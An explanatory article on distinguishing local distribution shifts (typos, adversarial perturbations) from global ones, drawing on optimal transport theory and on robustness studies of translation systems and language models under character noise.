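# Local distribution shifts: character noise, adversarial perturbations and the case for treating them separately from global shifts

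## What are local and global distribution shifts?

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a translation system trained on news articles may be used on social media comments, or a hospital may replace its scanner and feed the new images to software trained on the old ones. Models often perform worse under such shifts, sometimes much worse. Researchers have spent more than two decades classifying them, partly in the hope that each kind has its own remedy.

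Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed one of the simpler ways to classify distribution shifts. Local shifts affect inputs one at a time, as when a typist hits the wrong key or an attacker changes a letter to get past a filter. Global shifts affect the inputs as a whole, for example when the topic changes or a different population starts using the system. Michel also held that local shifts deserve methods of their own.

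### Learning from p, working on q

Each training example pairs an input x with its correct output y, and the training distribution p(x, y) is the probability of drawing that pair. For an English-French translator, p is high when x is an English sentence and y is a good French translation of it. The test distribution q(x, y) is the corresponding probability for the data on which people later use the model.

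Training also needs a score for mistakes. The loss, ℓ(x, y; θ), is a number that is never negative and that grows as the output of a model with parameters θ departs from y. Ideally a developer would choose θ to make the expected loss under p as small as possible. Nobody can compute that expectation, since nobody has the whole of p, so the developer takes n examples and minimises their average loss instead:

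(1/n) · [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ)]

This is called empirical risk minimisation. Statistical theory gives some assurance that a low average loss on the training examples means a low average loss on fresh draws from p, but it gives none about q. The average also puts little weight on rare inputs. Suppose that one training sentence in a thousand contains a typo, and that having a typo doubles the model's loss on a sentence. This raises the training average by 0.1%. If half the sentences under q contain typos, the same doubling raises the average there by 50%.

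"q differs from p" is too wide a definition to be much use by itself. Michel's example is a two-class task in which q reverses every label. Only the distribution has changed, yet no model can do well on both. People who study shifts therefore tend to assume that something stays fixed, and the four kinds that Michel lists differ in what that is:

- Covariate shift: p(x)·p(y | x) becomes q(x)·p(y | x). The inputs change, but the right answer to any given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) has the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night.
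- Label shift: p(y)·p(x | y) becomes q(y)·p(x | y). A disease becomes more common, for instance, while its symptoms stay the same.
- Concept shift: p(x)·p(y | x) becomes p(x)·q(y | x). The inputs are the same and the right answers differ, as when two professional translators follow different conventions.
- Subpopulation shift: α₁p₁ + … + α_K p_K becomes β₁p₁ + … + β_K p_K. The same K groups occur in different proportions.

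*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts between hospitals, cameras, countries, time periods and the like. It distinguishes subpopulation shift from what it calls domain generalization, where none of the test groups occur in the training data.

Each assumption makes some correction possible. Under covariate shift, for example, one can multiply the loss on each training example by q(x)/p(x), which turns the average under p into an average under q. But this works only if every input that occurs under q also has some probability under p. If the training data never contain the spelling "recieve", no weight will help with it. Typos may well satisfy the definition of covariate shift, then, even when reweighting, its standard remedy, can't correct for them.

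### A transformation of each input

Michel defines a shift from p to q as local if q can be obtained by applying a transformation T to the data points of p. Replacing x with T(x) in each pair (x, y) drawn from p gives pairs that follow q. T can be deterministic, such as deleting every accent from a French text, or random, such as swapping two letters in a randomly chosen word. If T is meaning-preserving, the output that was correct for x is also correct for T(x), so y can stay as it is.

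His two examples of local shifts are character-level or word-level noise and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a model fail without changing the right answer. He defines global shifts only as those that "cannot easily be modeled as local shifts".

The definition depends on what counts as "easily". Michel conceded that the category has no sharp boundary, because optimal transport can turn any distribution into any other, and he limited the word "local" to shifts that such a transformation describes best. So whether a shift is local depends partly on how good the available descriptions are.

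He distinguished local from global shifts because they are the subjects of large but distinct literatures. Researchers could study the two separately even if the same solution worked for both. He also made the stronger claim that local shift "can — and should — be addressed specifically".

Local shifts can be treated separately because anyone who knows T can apply it to clean data and produce as many labelled examples from q as they like. Next year's news can't be generated this way. It is harder to show that local shifts should be treated separately, since that requires general-purpose methods to do worse than specific ones. Michel supported this by pointing to his later chapter on adversarial perturbations of translation systems, which covers only one of his two examples.

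### Noise that ignores the model, and changes aimed at it

Those two examples differ in a way that matters a good deal to a defender. A typist who hits the wrong key has no idea what model will process the result, while an attacker may have studied it closely. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas for an image classifier f, with (x, y) drawn from p:

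corruption robustness = the average, over corruptions c, of P[f(c(x)) = y]

adversarial robustness = the minimum, over changes δ smaller than a budget b, of P[f(x + δ) = y]

In the first formula c is something like fog, blur or sensor noise, and each corruption counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. The second takes the worst δ for this particular f. (Read literally, it has a single δ for all images. Attackers usually pick a new one for each input, which can only push the accuracy lower.)

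Random noise defines a test distribution q that doesn't depend on the model, so two laboratories can test their systems on the same noisy data. An adversarial attack is a procedure that produces a different q for each model, and q changes again when the model is retrained. A saved set of adversarial examples therefore mostly tests whether attacks on one model also work on another.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares deliberately chosen token replacements with random ones. The attack picks positions in a text at random. At each one, it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss responds to a change of input, to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) that look most harmful. It then tries these and keeps the worst, provided it actually raises the loss. The control puts a random token at each position the attack changed,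 so both versions have the same number of edits in the same places, which isolates the effect of choosing the tokens. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models tested, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. These models are small, the largest Qwen having 1.5 billion parameters, and neither the chosen nor the random tokens have to preserve the sentence's meaning.

How much guided edits outperform random ones depends on the attacker's goal. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, compared random character edits with gradient-guided ones on translators that read text letter by letter. They first made one edit to every word and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. Their system scored about 32 on clean German text. Random swaps of neighbouring letters reduced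 the score to 4.74 and guided swaps to 4.94, so guidance did not help. It did help when the edit replaced one character with another, where guided edits reduced the score to 4.50 and random ones to 6.87. They then tried to remove one chosen word from the translation. The successful guided attacks needed 1.9 character changes on average in both German and French, while the random ones needed 6.5 in German and 7.7 in French.

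Ebrahimi and colleagues sensibly concluded that lowering BLEU is a poor test of an attacker when the system is this brittle. If random noise is heavy enough to ruin the output, an adversary can do little further damage. The difference between character noise and adversarial perturbations becomes clear when the edits are few or the goal is specific.

### Six cases

| Shift | Class | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
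| Somebody swaps two letters in random words | Local, random | One rule covers every sentence, and it ignores the model |
| An attacker edits letters so that a translator drops the word "not" | Local, adversarial | Each sentence gets its own edit, and the edit depends on the model |
| One dialect grows from 5% to 50% of a system's users | Global (subpopulation shift) | No sentence changes, only how often each kind occurs |
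| A question-answering system moves from Wikipedia to newspaper articles | Global | No usable rule turns an encyclopedia entry into a news story |
| A vision model moves from day to night | Unclear | Darkening is a transformation, but the scenes differ too |
| A translator moves from news to Reddit comments | Mixed | Typos come together with slang and new topics |

How to classify the shift from day to night depends on how accurately one wants to describe it. A program can darken a daytime photograph, and Hendrycks and Dietterich include brightness among their corruptions, but darkening does not add headlights or remove pedestrians. It may capture most of the change that matters for a road-sign classifier, but probably not for a system that predicts what pedestrians will do.

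Reddit comments are harder to classify as local or global. Michel collected some for a translation test set named MTNT and listed what made them unlike ordinary training text. Some of the list looks local, such as "recieve" for "receive", missing words and stray capitals. In the English comments he counted 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, against 0.21 in a standard news test set. A dictionary could perhaps handle other items, such as "tbh" for "to be honest". But "sub" on Reddit means a community on the site, so the same spelling needs a different translation, which is closer to concept shift. The comments also differ in content, and no rule applied to a newspaper sentence will produce a joke about last night's thread. Michel classified the whole shift as global, which is defensible for the mixture, though it means that a fair number of plain typos count as global.

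Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use the same two words in a way that allows for mixtures. Their shift has two settings, ε and ρ. To get a point Z₂ of the test distribution, start from a point Z₁ of the training distribution:

Z₂ = Z₁ + N, with N no longer than ε, in at least a fraction 1 − ρ of cases

Z₂ = C, where C can be anything at all, in the remaining cases

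The first line is the local part and the second is the global part. When ρ is zero, every point moves a short distance, and when ε is zero, a few points can move any distance while the rest stay in place. *When Environments Shift* (2026) adopts this definition for safe planning.

This distinction differs somewhat from Michel's. Aolaritei and colleagues use "local" to mean a short distance, while Michel uses it to mean a transformation of each input, however drastic. Putting a whole article into capitals is local in Michel's sense, but it is a very large change if distance is measured by the number of changed characters. The definition from Aolaritei and colleagues also requires a distance between inputs, and Michel notes that sentences have no standard one. In the Reddit example, a comment with both a typo and a new topic has to count as part of the global shift. Since most comments are about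 something that the newspapers did not cover, ρ would have to be close to 1, and at ρ = 1 the definition admits every possible test distribution. The definition can therefore describe a mixed shift, but it is only useful when the global part is small.

### Two other ways to divide the field

Some researchers do not separate local shifts from global ones. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) bring together research on three problems for language models: adversarial examples, changes of domain, and dataset biases (accidental patterns in training data, such as the word "never" being associated with one label). They treat all three as covariate shift, and describe an adversarial perturbation as a "subtle" domain shift, in which the new domain closely surrounds the old one. A method that helps with one of the three sometimes does harm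 on another, and researchers who test on only one will not notice. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore want a benchmark that covers all three.

That is a good reason to test on everything together, but the survey itself describes two differences among the three. Researchers score a model on a new domain by its accuracy on a fixed dataset, but they usually score adversarial robustness by how often an attack succeeds and how many queries it needs, because the examples are specific to one victim model. Li and colleagues also warn that gradient-guided attacks can produce text that people would label differently. The original label is then wrong, and the example no longer fits the covariate-shift assumption used to group the three together.

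Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, divide the field along another line altogether. They look at features z of an image that do not determine its label, such as colour or background, and ask whether a feature occurs in both distributions:

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features that occur in both

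Diversity shift measures how common new features are, and correlation shift measures how much the relation between familiar features and the label has changed. Correlation shift gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

This division is meant for choosing and testing training algorithms. Ye and colleagues compared fifteen algorithms designed for distribution shift with plain average-loss training, on four datasets where diversity shift dominates and three where correlation shift does. None consistently did better than average-loss training on both groups. Three did better on diversity shift and worse on correlation shift, and two did the reverse. They advise estimating which shift is present before choosing an algorithm.

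A local shift in Michel's sense can resemble either diversity shift or correlation shift. Typos introduce strings that were absent from the training data, which looks like diversity shift. Coloured MNIST, a correlation-shift dataset, contains handwritten digits in red or green, with the link between colour and label reversed from training to test. If the reversal is exact, swapping red and green turns p into q. That transformation is very short, so the shift is local by Michel's definition, although researchers generally discuss this dataset under the heading of spurious correlations. A developer who knew the rule could recolour the training digits at random, so that colour carried no information about the label. The fifteen algorithms are not given the rule. Plain average-loss training classified 29.9% of the test digits correctly, and the best of the fifteen classified 60.2% correctly.

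## If any distribution can be transported into any other, does "local" mean anything?

If optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, can link any p to any q, then Michel's definition makes nearly every shift local, including the changes of topic and population that he wanted to call global. He reserved "local" for shifts that a transformation describes best. Whether that solves the problem depends on what transport can do and on what "best" means.

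### Maps and plans

In 1781 Gaspard Monge posed the oldest version of the transport problem. He wanted a function T that sends each point x to exactly one point, T(x), so that the moved points follow the distribution q. Among such functions, he wanted the one with the lowest average cost, where c(x, T(x)) is the cost of moving x to T(x).

For text there may be no such function. Suppose that p contains only the sentence "Thank you", while under q half the messages are "Thank you" and half are "Thanks". T has to send "Thank you" to one of the two, so it can't produce both. More generally, T must send all of a sentence's probability to a single destination. A deterministic map therefore exists only if the sentences of p can be sorted into groups whose total probabilities exactly match those of the sentences of q, which would hardly ever be possible for two real collections of text. (Continuous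 measurements avoid this difficulty, because no single value has any probability.) Michel's remark that an optimal transport map links any two distributions is therefore slightly too strong for text.

This doesn't save the definition, because T may also be random. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician and economist, gave the problem its random form in 1942. A transport plan γ(x, x′) states how much probability moves from x to x′. It has to use up all of p and add up to all of q:

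Σ over x′ of γ(x, x′) = p(x)

Σ over x of γ(x, x′) = q(x′)

Dividing γ(x, x′) by p(x) gives the probability that x turns into x′, so every plan is also a random transformation. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (Mémoli, Vose and Williamson, 2024) lists several ways to construct a plan, and one always exists because γ(x, x′) = p(x)·q(x′) works for any p and q. The transformation given by this product plan ignores its input. To turn news into Reddit comments, it discards each news sentence and draws a comment from q.

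Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, used the correspondence between plans and random transformations to prove that their classification of shifts is exhaustive, since any two distributions are linked by some random transformation. Usually many transformations link them, so knowing p and q exactly isn't enough to tell which one occurred. For example, if p and q are both a fair coin, leaving every coin alone, turning every coin over and tossing every coin again all turn p into q.

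The same fact appears in a more striking form in Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, who proved that any distribution shift is equivalent to a perturbation of the data. They start from the cheapest plan γ* and work out how often each displacement δ occurs:

P(δ) = ∫ γ*(s, s + δ) ds

Adding the displacements to the training data gives the test distribution, so any neural network has the same average loss on the perturbed training data as on the test data. But each displacement must be added to the right point, and P(δ) only gives how common each displacement is overall. Suppose half the points are at 0, half are at 1, and all of them end up at 0. Then half the displacements are 0 and half are −1. Adding these to the points at random would put a quarter of the points at −1 and leave another quarter at 1.

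The theorem that every shift is a data perturbation is correct, but it is much less useful to a defender than it seems, because the perturbation may change the label as well as the input. Jiang and colleagues, who proved the theorem, remark that generating both changes at once is complicated and that many adversarial training methods are mainly designed for changes to the input. They perturb the model's weights instead of the data, to keep its predictions fair to different groups when the population changes.

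### What the labels rule out

Because Michel's T changes only the input x, the proportions of the labels have to stay the same. If a disease goes from 1% of patients to 5%, no transformation of the patients' scans will account for it. (Iacovissi and colleagues avoid this limit in their theorem by letting the transformation change labels too.)

How much this excludes depends on how detailed the outputs are. In a sentiment task with two labels, it only fixes the share of positive reviews, so a shift from film reviews to kettle reviews can still meet the requirement. In translation, y is a whole French sentence, so the French sentences must have exactly the same distribution before and after the shift. That rules out a shift from news articles to Reddit comments, whose translations clearly have different distributions. For translation, then, carrying the labels along answers most of the objection.

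A second limit applies if T is label-blind, meaning it may use x but not y. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 are equally common and the correct label always equals the input, so a model that copies its input makes no errors. If T flips each input with probability 0.1 and leaves the label unchanged, an input of 1 under q has the label 1 nine times out of ten. Copying is still the best policy, but the lowest achievable error rises from 0 to 0.1.

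No transformation that ignores the label can undo this. Suppose a transformation turns a 0 into a 1 with probability a, and a 1 into a 0 with probability b. It would have to output 0 for every example labelled 0. Nine tenths of these examples have the input 0, which requires a = 0, and the rest have the input 1, which requires b = 1. The examples labelled 1 require a = 1 and b = 0 by the same reasoning, which contradicts those values.

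The flip has an inverse as a matrix, but its entries are 1.125 and −0.125, which aren't probabilities. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) notes that the inverse of a corruption is generally not a random transformation. The inverse can still recover population averages, even though no individual input can be repaired. If 58% of the flipped inputs are 1, for example, the share before flipping was (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60%. The paper uses such inverses to correct the loss function, so that someone with only corrupted training data can estimate the loss on clean data.

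They also measure how much of the difference between distributions a corruption T destroys. The coefficient α(T) is the largest fraction of the distance between any two distributions that can remain after applying T to both. Distance here means the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. The coefficient is 0.8 for the flip, 1 for an invertible function, and 0 for a transformation that produces the same distribution whatever it receives.

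This excludes the transformation that ignores its input and draws from q, whose coefficient is 0, but it excludes little else. A code book that assigns a different Reddit comment to every news sentence is invertible, so its coefficient is 1, yet nobody would call it a local shift.

In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell defined an ordering based on information loss. Let A and B be two kinds of evidence about the same label, such as a sharp scan and a blurred one. A is at least as informative as B if some transformation can turn A into B without using the label. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when A allows an average loss at least as low as B's in every decision problem. In many pairs, neither kind of evidence is at least as informative as the other.

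A label-blind transformation therefore cannot make the inputs more informative about the labels. If customers on a new website start writing "five stars" in their reviews, the text becomes a better guide to their opinion, and no label-blind transformation can turn the old reviews into the new ones. So label-blind transformations cannot transport every labelled distribution into every other.

Requiring local shifts to be label-blind could exclude adversarial perturbations, one of Michel's two examples. Iacovissi and colleagues classify ordinary noise in the inputs as a transformation of x alone, but adversarial noise as a transformation that depends on both x and y, presumably because an attacker wants to know which predictions are correct and therefore worth attacking. However, an attacker can often use the model's own prediction instead of the label, and the attack is then label-blind.

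Attacks that use the label can even add information. In the earlier example, T flips each input with probability 0.1 and the model copies the result. If an attacker who knows the labels then flips every input that the model gets right and leaves the others alone, the model is always wrong. But a new model that learned to reverse its input would always be right, so the best achievable error falls from 0.1 to 0.

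### How far each input moves

Label-blindness limits what a transformation can do, but it doesn't separate typos from topics in a sentiment task. A natural repair is to demand that local shifts move each input only a short distance. This requires a distance d(x, x′) between inputs, from which one can define a distance between distributions:

W₁(p, q) = the lowest average of d(x, x′) that any transport plan achieves

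W∞(p, q) = the lowest maximum of d(x, x′) that any transport plan achieves

These are both Wasserstein distances. In Mémoli and colleagues' garden analogy for W₁, p is where the soil lies, q is where the gardener wants it, and W₁ is the least work needed to move it there. W∞ is the longest distance any soil has to travel under the plan that keeps that distance as short as possible. If moving a point counts as 1 however far it goes, and leaving it counts as 0, the lowest possible average is the share of the soil that has to move, which statisticians call the total variation distance.

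Two small shifts show how much the choice among the three matters. Distance here is the number of character edits. In the first shift, every sentence gets a single typo, and no typo produces another sentence of p. In the second, the training data cover two topics, any text on one topic is 100 edits away from any text on the other, and the proportions of the topics change from 50/50 to 51/49.

| Shift | Average distance | Maximum distance | Share that has to move |
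| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One typo in every sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Two topics, from 50/50 to 51/49 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Only one text in a hundred has to change topic, but that takes 100 edits, so the average distance is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as for the typos. The maximum distance is 1 for the typos and 100 for the change of topic. This difference matters for training methods that prepare a model for every q within some Wasserstein distance of p, since a budget of 1 on the average allows both shifts, while a budget of 1 on the maximum allows only the typos. In the terms of Aolaritei and colleagues, the typos have ε = 1 and ρ = 0, and the change of topic has ε = 0 and ρ = 0.01.

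The maximum is a blunt measure, though. A change from 50/50 to 50.001/49.999 also has a maximum distance of 100, although nobody would notice it. If a typing program completely garbles one sentence in a million, the maximum distance jumps to the length of that sentence, even if all the others contain only one typo each.

A more serious problem is that the number of edits is a poor guide to what matters. If a program shuffles the letters inside every word, a twenty-word sentence can end up sixty or more edits from the original, which in this example is most of the distance to a sentence on another topic. Yet the rule is very simple and clearly acts on one input at a time. Meanwhile, a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The drug is not approved" becomes "The drug is now approved". A limit high enough to allow the shuffled words will also allow many reversals of meaning,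 and even a limit of one edit allows this one.

One option is to find a better distance. In *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) try to learn one from examples of how things actually moved. They note that using straight-line distance can produce implausible shortcuts. Migrating birds follow routes, for example, but a plan that minimises straight-line distance may match each bird with whichever bird is nearest a week later.

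Their method needs a few pairs in which somebody has recorded both where a point started and where it ended. It adds up the products of these displacements in a matrix Σ and replaces straight-line distance with

d(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − x′) )

where I is the identity matrix and η sets how strongly the recorded pairs count. Travel becomes cheaper in the directions in which points have been seen to move. If λ is the strength of such a direction in Σ, distances along it shrink by a factor of √(1/(1 + ηλ)), so with ηλ = 99 a distance of 10 counts as 1. Distances at right angles to every recorded displacement stay the same.

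The clearest test for this question comes from Naumann and colleagues, who rotated two crescents of 150 points each by a known angle. Rotation is a standard example of a transformation applied to each input. They measured the average distance between a plan's predicted destinations and the true ones. After a rotation of 10 degrees, the ordinary optimal transport plan had an error of only 0.04. After 90 degrees its error was 1.33, because it sent points to nearby places rather than around the circle. With 40 recorded pairs of starting points and destinations, and a version of the method that allows curved routes, the error at 90 degrees fell to 0.10. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that starting points no longer matched their destinations, the error was 1.18.

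So the optimal transport map from p to q may not be the transformation that took place, even when the real one is as simple as a rotation. This somewhat weakens the original objection. Optimal transport always gives some transformation, so finding one is not evidence that anything like it happened.

Fewer pairs were enough for some of the real data. One dataset contained hourly readings of temperature, energy use and other measures from a house, and the task was to match each reading with the one an hour later. The error was 0.26 without recorded pairs, 0.20 with one, 0.06 with five and 0.01 with twenty. Over a six-hour gap, the error fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.84 without pairs to 1.72 with one and 0.63 with twenty.

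Naumann and colleagues worked with measurements and positions, not text. A similar method for text might use the corrections people make to their own typing, which would place "recieve" close to "receive" and leave a change of topic far away. But the method only works if there are pairs to record. A typo has a clean counterpart because the writer had a particular word in mind, whereas a Reddit joke has no such counterpart in a newspaper. The existence of natural pairs may be a better sign of a local shift than distance is.

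### Simple maps

The example of shuffled letters suggests another way to define "local", which is to require that the transformation be simple, however far it moves the data. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) develops this idea to help an operator who has just learned that the data have changed and needs to know how. It explains a shift with a transport map that a person can understand.

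Since many maps lead from p to q, and the cheapest may be hopelessly complicated, they restrict the search to a set Ω of understandable maps. Usually no map in Ω reaches q exactly, so they look for a compromise:

minimise, over T in Ω, the average of c(x, T(x)) + λ · (distance between the transformed data and q)

They propose two such sets. A k-sparse map changes at most k features of the data. A k-cluster map divides the data into k groups and moves each group by its own fixed amount. A smaller k gives a simpler map and usually a worse fit. To measure the fit they define

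PercentExplained = 1 − W₂²(transformed p, q) / W₂²(p, q)

where W₂² is the lowest average squared distance of any plan. A map that turns p into q exactly scores 1, and a map that does nothing scores 0.

In US census data, for instance, Kulinski and Inouye took men as p and women as q, with age, education and income as features. The difference in averages showed that women were about 20 percentage points less likely to earn over $50,000. A map with four clusters showed that much of the gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the chance of a high income was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women. The map describes a difference between two populations, and they warn against reading such maps as causes.

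PercentExplained could measure how local a shift is, and results on text fit this reading fairly well. Kulinski and Inouye represented each online comment by which of about 30,000 words it contains, and looked for the few words whose addition or removal would best turn comments about women into comments about men. The three best were "man", "men" and "woman", and changing them accounted for at most about 10% of the shift. A short rule therefore explains little of the difference between the two populations of comments, as one would expect of a global shift.

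However, the measure inherits all the problems of the distance it uses, and Kulinski and Inouye acknowledge that poorly scaled features can make an explanation misleading. Simplicity also depends on the language used to write the map. "Swap two neighbouring letters" is one line of code, but in their representation each misspelling is a new word, so the same typos would change thousands of features at once and look extremely complicated. Their maps are also deterministic, while most noise is random.

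Kulinski and Inouye's third example shows why treating localness as a matter of degree is more useful than classifying each shift as local or global. It uses microscope slides of tissue from five hospitals, and most of the literature would call the differences between hospitals a global shift. They trained a generative model to redraw a slide from one hospital as if it came from another. The redrawn slides differed mainly in how strongly the hospital stains its tissue, and each hospital had its own characteristic level. A difference in staining is close to a transformation of each image, and they recommend varying the colours of the training images to prepare for a new hospital.

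Different patients and diseases may account for another part of the shift, which a method like this can miss. In photographs of faces, such a generative model reproduced changes of style but sometimes failed at larger changes of content, such as from people in hats to bald people. This kind of model may therefore make a shift look more local than it is.

### Rules known in advance and answers that stay right

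All the transport methods above start from samples of both p and q. They can help an operator understand a change that has already happened, but they don't help a developer prepare for one, because a developer with plenty of labelled data from q could simply train on it. However, a developer who knows which keys are neighbours can produce typos in advance.

This suggests a third repair, which is to call a shift local only if someone can state the transformation in advance. This definition also fits adversarial perturbations, because a defender who doesn't know which edit an attacker will make to a given sentence can still list the permitted edits and run the same search against the model. Whether a shift is local then depends on what the person classifying it knows, just as a defence depends on what the defender knows. A teacher who has marked a thousand essays by learners of French can predict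 their misspellings, but an engineer who has never read one can't. Even Iacovissi and colleagues, whose framework covers every possible shift, assume a known transformation for most of their analysis, since the two distributions alone don't determine it.

Neither simplicity nor advance knowledge is enough without some further condition. Suppose a developer has a large archive of Reddit comments. The rule "throw away the sentence and draw a comment from the archive" is very simple, and the developer knows it in advance, but it is the same empty transformation that raised the problem.

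The old answer no longer fits the new input. If x was a sentence from a newspaper and y its French translation, then y is not a translation of the comment that replaced x. The fourth repair is therefore to require that T preserve meaning. This excludes the empty transformation, the code book and the change from "now" to "not", but allows the shuffled letters as long as a reader can still work out the words. Measuring whether a change has kept the meaning is a separate and difficult problem, especially for attacks on translation systems.

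The requirement fits the earlier point about information. If people can still read the right answer off every transformed input, the best achievable error does not rise, so any increase in a model's error is avoidable. If the noise has made the right answer unrecoverable, as when a typo turns "form" into "from" in a sentence that allows both, no model that sees only that sentence can avoid all of the loss.

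Requiring a transformation to preserve meaning is too weak a condition when the labels are coarse. For example, a transformation could replace each positive film review with a positive kettle review and each negative film review with a negative kettle review, and every label would stay correct. But a developer would need kettle reviews with known labels to do this, which are labelled data from q, whereas a program that adds typos needs no labelled data. The two conditions work better together than either does alone. A shift is local to the extent that we can account for it with a rule that keeps correct answers correct and that we can apply without labelled data from q.

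Something like this seems to be the best reading of what Michel meant by shifts that a transformation describes best. Locality is then a matter of degree, since a transformation can account for more or less of a shift and keep more or fewer of the answers correct. Distance can be evidence that a shift is local, but it isn't the criterion. "Best" also implies comparing the transformation with other descriptions of the same change.

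The usual alternative to transforming examples is to reweight them. Iacovissi and colleagues consider selection bias, where some examples are more likely than others to end up in the data. The standard definition multiplies the probability of each example by a weight. They prove that this reweighting is a random transformation only if every weight is 1. Some random transformation always links the two distributions, but they write that it "would not reflect the 'natural' definition".

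The dialect that grows from 5% to 50% of a system's users is a similar case. Describing this shift as a change of weights takes two numbers, since the probability of each dialect sentence is multiplied by 10 and that of every other sentence by about 0.53. Describing it as a transformation requires translating about 47% of the non-dialect sentences into the dialect. If the dialect differs only in spelling, a short program could do that, and it would be reasonable to call the shift local. If the speakers also use different words and talk about different things, the two weights are by far the better description.

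The weights are also the easier remedy, unless the training data contain none of the dialect. In that case, a program that rewrites standard sentences may be the best a developer can do until new data arrive.

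## What does character noise do to language models?

Typos are among the clearest examples of a local shift. Readers barely notice most of them, but language models can make serious errors on misspelled text because the input they receive is quite different from what a reader sees.

### How a typo reaches a model

Most language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into common words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each of these tokens with a number. The model then looks up an embedding for each number, which is a list of values learned in training. "Melted" may well be a single token that occurred many thousands of times in the training data. "Meltde" is unlikely to be in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer assembles it from pieces such as "melt" and "de". The token numbers don't encode the fact that the two spellings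 contain the same six letters.

A few typos can make a text take up many more tokens. In an example from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keyboard typos increased a school maths problem from 48 tokens to 63. The correct answer was 14, but the model answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

Character-level models don't need a vocabulary of whole words, but they still depend on familiar letter patterns. One common design slides small filters along each word, and each filter responds to certain sequences of letters. If a filter covers six letters, one wrong letter can change six of its outputs, which may be all of them in a short word.

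### The translators of 2017

Character-based translation systems were attractive at the time because they handled rare and unseen words well. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested how well three systems translated misspelled text into English. The first, char2char, reads and writes single characters. The second, Nematus, works with word pieces, much as language models do today. The third, charCNN, treats a text as a series of words but builds its representation of each word from the letters, using filters like those described above.

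They tested the systems on transcripts of TED talks, to which they added four kinds of synthetic noise:

- Swap: two neighbouring letters inside a word change places ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- Middle random: all the letters except the first and last change order ("nisoe").
- Fully random: all the letters change order ("iones").
- Keyboard: a neighbouring key replaces one letter ("noide").

For natural noise they needed errors that people had really made, but they had no collection of misspelled texts with translations. They therefore gathered misspellings of single words from Wikipedia edit histories in French and German, and from the writing of people learning German and Czech. They replaced each word in the test with a recorded misspelling wherever they had one, which changed about 40% of the German words.

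The BLEU scores for German were as follows.

| System | Clean | Swap | Keyboard | Fully random | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Nematus was nearly as good as charCNN on clean text, but its scores fell more with swaps, keyboard typos and natural errors, as one would expect if misspellings break up its word pieces. The table doesn't show that human errors are less harmful than synthetic ones. Natural errors appeared to do the least damage, but they affected only two words in five, while the keyboard noise put a typo in every word.

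This is far more noise than most text contains. Michel counted about two spelling errors per hundred words in Reddit comments. But when Belinkov and Bisk varied the share of misspelled words, even small amounts of noise reduced the scores substantially.

People handle character noise much better than these systems do. Belinkov and Bisk gave a native German speaker the German version of a well-known internet joke, a paragraph written in scrambled words about how readable scrambled words are. The speaker didn't know the joke but translated it without trouble. The char2char model produced a repetitive sentence about "Cambridge Universtten", and Nematus copied most of the scrambled words unchanged. For noise of this kind, the right answer was still recoverable from the input, so the systems' losses were avoidable.

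An obvious remedy is to correct the spelling first. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker for every error. Natural errors had reduced the French score from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it to 21.4, recovering just under a fifth of the loss. In German, errors had reduced the score from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it to 25.0, recovering about a third. In Czech, correction lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often had a long list of possible Czech word endings, and the first was evidently not a good guess.

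### Training on one noise and testing on another

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text. They kept the same sentences and translations and misspelled the input side, once for each kind of noise. For mixtures, they picked one kind at random for each sentence. These are some of the German results:

| Training text | Clean | Fully random | Keyboard | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
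| Clean | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Fully random | 33.65 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard | 32.87 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Random and keyboard | 32.03 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
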